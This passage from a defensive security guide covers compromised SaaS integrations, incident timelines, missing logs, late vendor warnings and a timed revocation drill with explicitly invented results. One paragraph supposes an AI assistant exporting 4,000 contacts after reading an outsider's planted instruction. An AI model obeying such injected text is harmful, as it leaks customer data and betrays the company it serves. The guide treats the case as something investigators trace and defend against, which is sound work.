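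The attacker began trying the stolen credentials on 14 November, 27 days after the Okta compromise, and entered Cloudflare's internal wiki and bug database the next day. On 16 November the attacker created an ordinary-looking user account in case Cloudflare removed the integration account. The pages the attacker read included tickets about replacing secrets and about the response to the Okta breach itself. A company should therefore keep its response notes where the suspected credentials can't reach them.

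Cloudflare noticed on 23 November, when the attacker added the integration account to an administrators' group. An automatic alert followed two minutes later.

| Time after the alert | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 minutes | Staff begin to investigate |
| 35 minutes | They disable the integration account |
| 1 hour 23 minutes | They find and disable the spare account |
| 5 hours 31 minutes | They block the attacker's known addresses |
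| 18 hours 44 minutes | Last known activity by the attacker |
| 19 hours 59 minutes | They remove remote-control software that the attacker had installed |

The first response was quick, but the attacker remained active for most of a day because they had gained other ways in besides the original credential. Responders should look for new users, new keys and installed software before declaring an intrusion over.

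Cloudflare then replaced more than 5,000 credentials, and its emergency work lasted until 5 January. Prince and colleagues report that the attacker did not reach customer data. Disabling the four missed credentials in October would have taken little effort. If staff believe that nobody uses a credential, they should disable it first, because doing so will either break nothing or show them that it is still in use.

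### Missing logs and late warnings

Some of the evidence belongs to another company, some costs extra, and some disappears before anyone looks for it. Kinsella's company, Tines, had to ask both Klue and Salesforce what the attackers had done in its account. RH-ISAC warns that some services do not have access logs readily available and that how quickly a vendor responds depends on its contract.

Microsoft improved its monitoring of Salesforce in July 2026, according to *A single entry point can rapidly expand to greater enterprise impacts* (Fadilpašić, 2026). Defender now receives Salesforce events almost immediately and identifies the connected application and its scopes. It can send an alert when an application uses a new address or reads a new kind of object. It also gives each application a risk score from 0 to 100 and lists those unused for 90 days or more.

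These alarms match the signs in the Drift and Klue thefts well, but the faster event feed requires Salesforce's Shield Event Monitoring product. Microsoft also limits searches of the raw data to 30 days. An investigator who started on 19 November 2025, when Salesforce noticed the Gainsight activity, could have searched back to 20 October and perhaps found the test of the tokens, but a week later the test would have fallen outside the search window. To investigate older activity, a company has to copy the logs elsewhere.

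Even paid logs may lack the details a defender needs. Datadog notes that one Salesforce log of API use records the caller's IP address but not its software, while two others record both. In an afternoon, a defender can check what each log records by looking up a known call.

An AI agent's actions are harder to trace because platforms often record them under the user's name. Suppose the log shows that the manufacturer's sales manager exported 4,000 contacts at 3 a.m. The manager may have done it, or the assistant may have done it as part of a scheduled task, after reading an outsider's instruction, or at the request of a thief using the manager's account. If the log includes the application's client ID, the investigator can tell whether the export came from the manager or the assistant. To find out why the assistant exported the contacts, the investigator needs a record of its tasks and the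 text it had read, and the vendor may have the only copy. Before signing a contract, the company should ask how long the vendor keeps that record.

Warnings can also arrive late because a vendor does not yet understand a breach. Context.ai found its intruder in March 2026, but its *Security Incident Response Statement* on the stolen tokens is dated 19 April. In the weeks between, most users had no reason to revoke those tokens. A vendor that finds an intruder near its token store should tell every customer to revoke their tokens at once, even without proof that the intruder copied anything. Some customers would reconnect their tools unnecessarily, but that does much less harm than leaving stolen tokens active.

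Klue's customers learned of the breach at different times. LastPass heard on 12 June, according to CyberInsider's *LastPass says customer data exposed in Klue supply chain breach*. Huntress's published account, reported in Help Net Security's *Klue breach lead to Salesforce data theft, Huntress affected* (2026), describes a general alert on 13 June that did not identify the affected customers, followed by the extortion emails on 16 June. Autodesk, which was unaffected, heard from Klue that same day. OneTrust (2026) identified the activity in its own Salesforce data on 17 June, five days after the activity had ended.

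A customer may see the effects of a breach before anyone explains them. Cloudflare's Drift connection stopped working on 20 August, three days before Cloudflare received a warning. In the 2023 Okta breach, Cloudflare detected the intruder more than 24 hours before Okta notified it (Cloudflare, 2023). When a vendor or platform suddenly cuts a connection, the integration's owner should ask why and check the logs that day instead of simply reconnecting.

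Regulators can pass on warnings to companies that have no direct contract with the vendor. In its alert on Klue, FINRA told brokerage firms to find out whether they or their critical vendors used Klue. It listed addresses to search for, along with unusual API activity, odd token use and bursts of automated queries, and advised firms to replace tokens and end sessions immediately. After the Gainsight breach, FINRA had also contacted firms whose answers to a questionnaire about their vendors revealed an indirect link to Gainsight, which few companies could have found from their own records.

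### A timed drill

A company can measure how quickly it could respond by revoking one real integration everywhere and timing each step. The integration should matter enough that someone would miss it, but not so much that an outage would endanger customers. The team warns the owner and agrees on how to restore the connection, but the people who revoke it should work only from the inventory and the trust map.

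The following invented results are for the manufacturer's AI assistant.

| Step | Time from the start | What the team found |
|---|---|---|
| Someone with authority approves the revocation | 0:20 | One of the two authorised people was on holiday |
| Google disables the application | 0:28 | No problem |
| The refresh token stops working | 0:30 | No problem |
| The last access token stops working | 1:05 | It worked until it expired |
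| The customer database and chat connections end | 1:35 | The chat key also ran a stock report, which stopped |
| Owners replace the keys found in readable records | 4:20 | One key had no owner |
| The vendor's security contact replies | 6:05 | The address in the inventory was out of date |

The vendor holds the tokens, so the team can't test them itself. It can ask the vendor to make a test call with each token, then look for the refusal in the platform's log. A "disconnected" message in the assistant does not prove that access was revoked, because the vendor may have deleted its copy of a token that the platform still accepts.

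Suppose a thief copies records at a steady rate for 24 hours, an alarm sounds after one hour, and the team takes another hour and 35 minutes to close the database connection. The thief gets about 11% of the records. The same team would be far too late to stop an export like Cloudflare's, where only an alarm during the thief's earlier exploration would help. In this drill, naming a third person who can approve a revocation would probably save more time than new software.

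The team should leave the connection off for at least a full working day, since some failures appear only when a scheduled job runs. Real outages can last much longer. Salesforce and Salesloft were reconnected on 7 September 2025, according to SecurityWeek (2025), 18 days after the tokens were revoked. Gainsight's *Supporting Our Customers and Community* (2025) describes a team the company set up to help customers keep working while Salesforce had disabled the Gainsight app. The integration's owner should therefore explain how the department would manage for three weeks, and try the most important task by hand during the drill.

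When the drill ends, an administrator reconnects the assistant with new credentials and only the permissions it still needs. The team then asks the vendor to try the old tokens again to confirm that reconnecting the assistant has not reactivated them.
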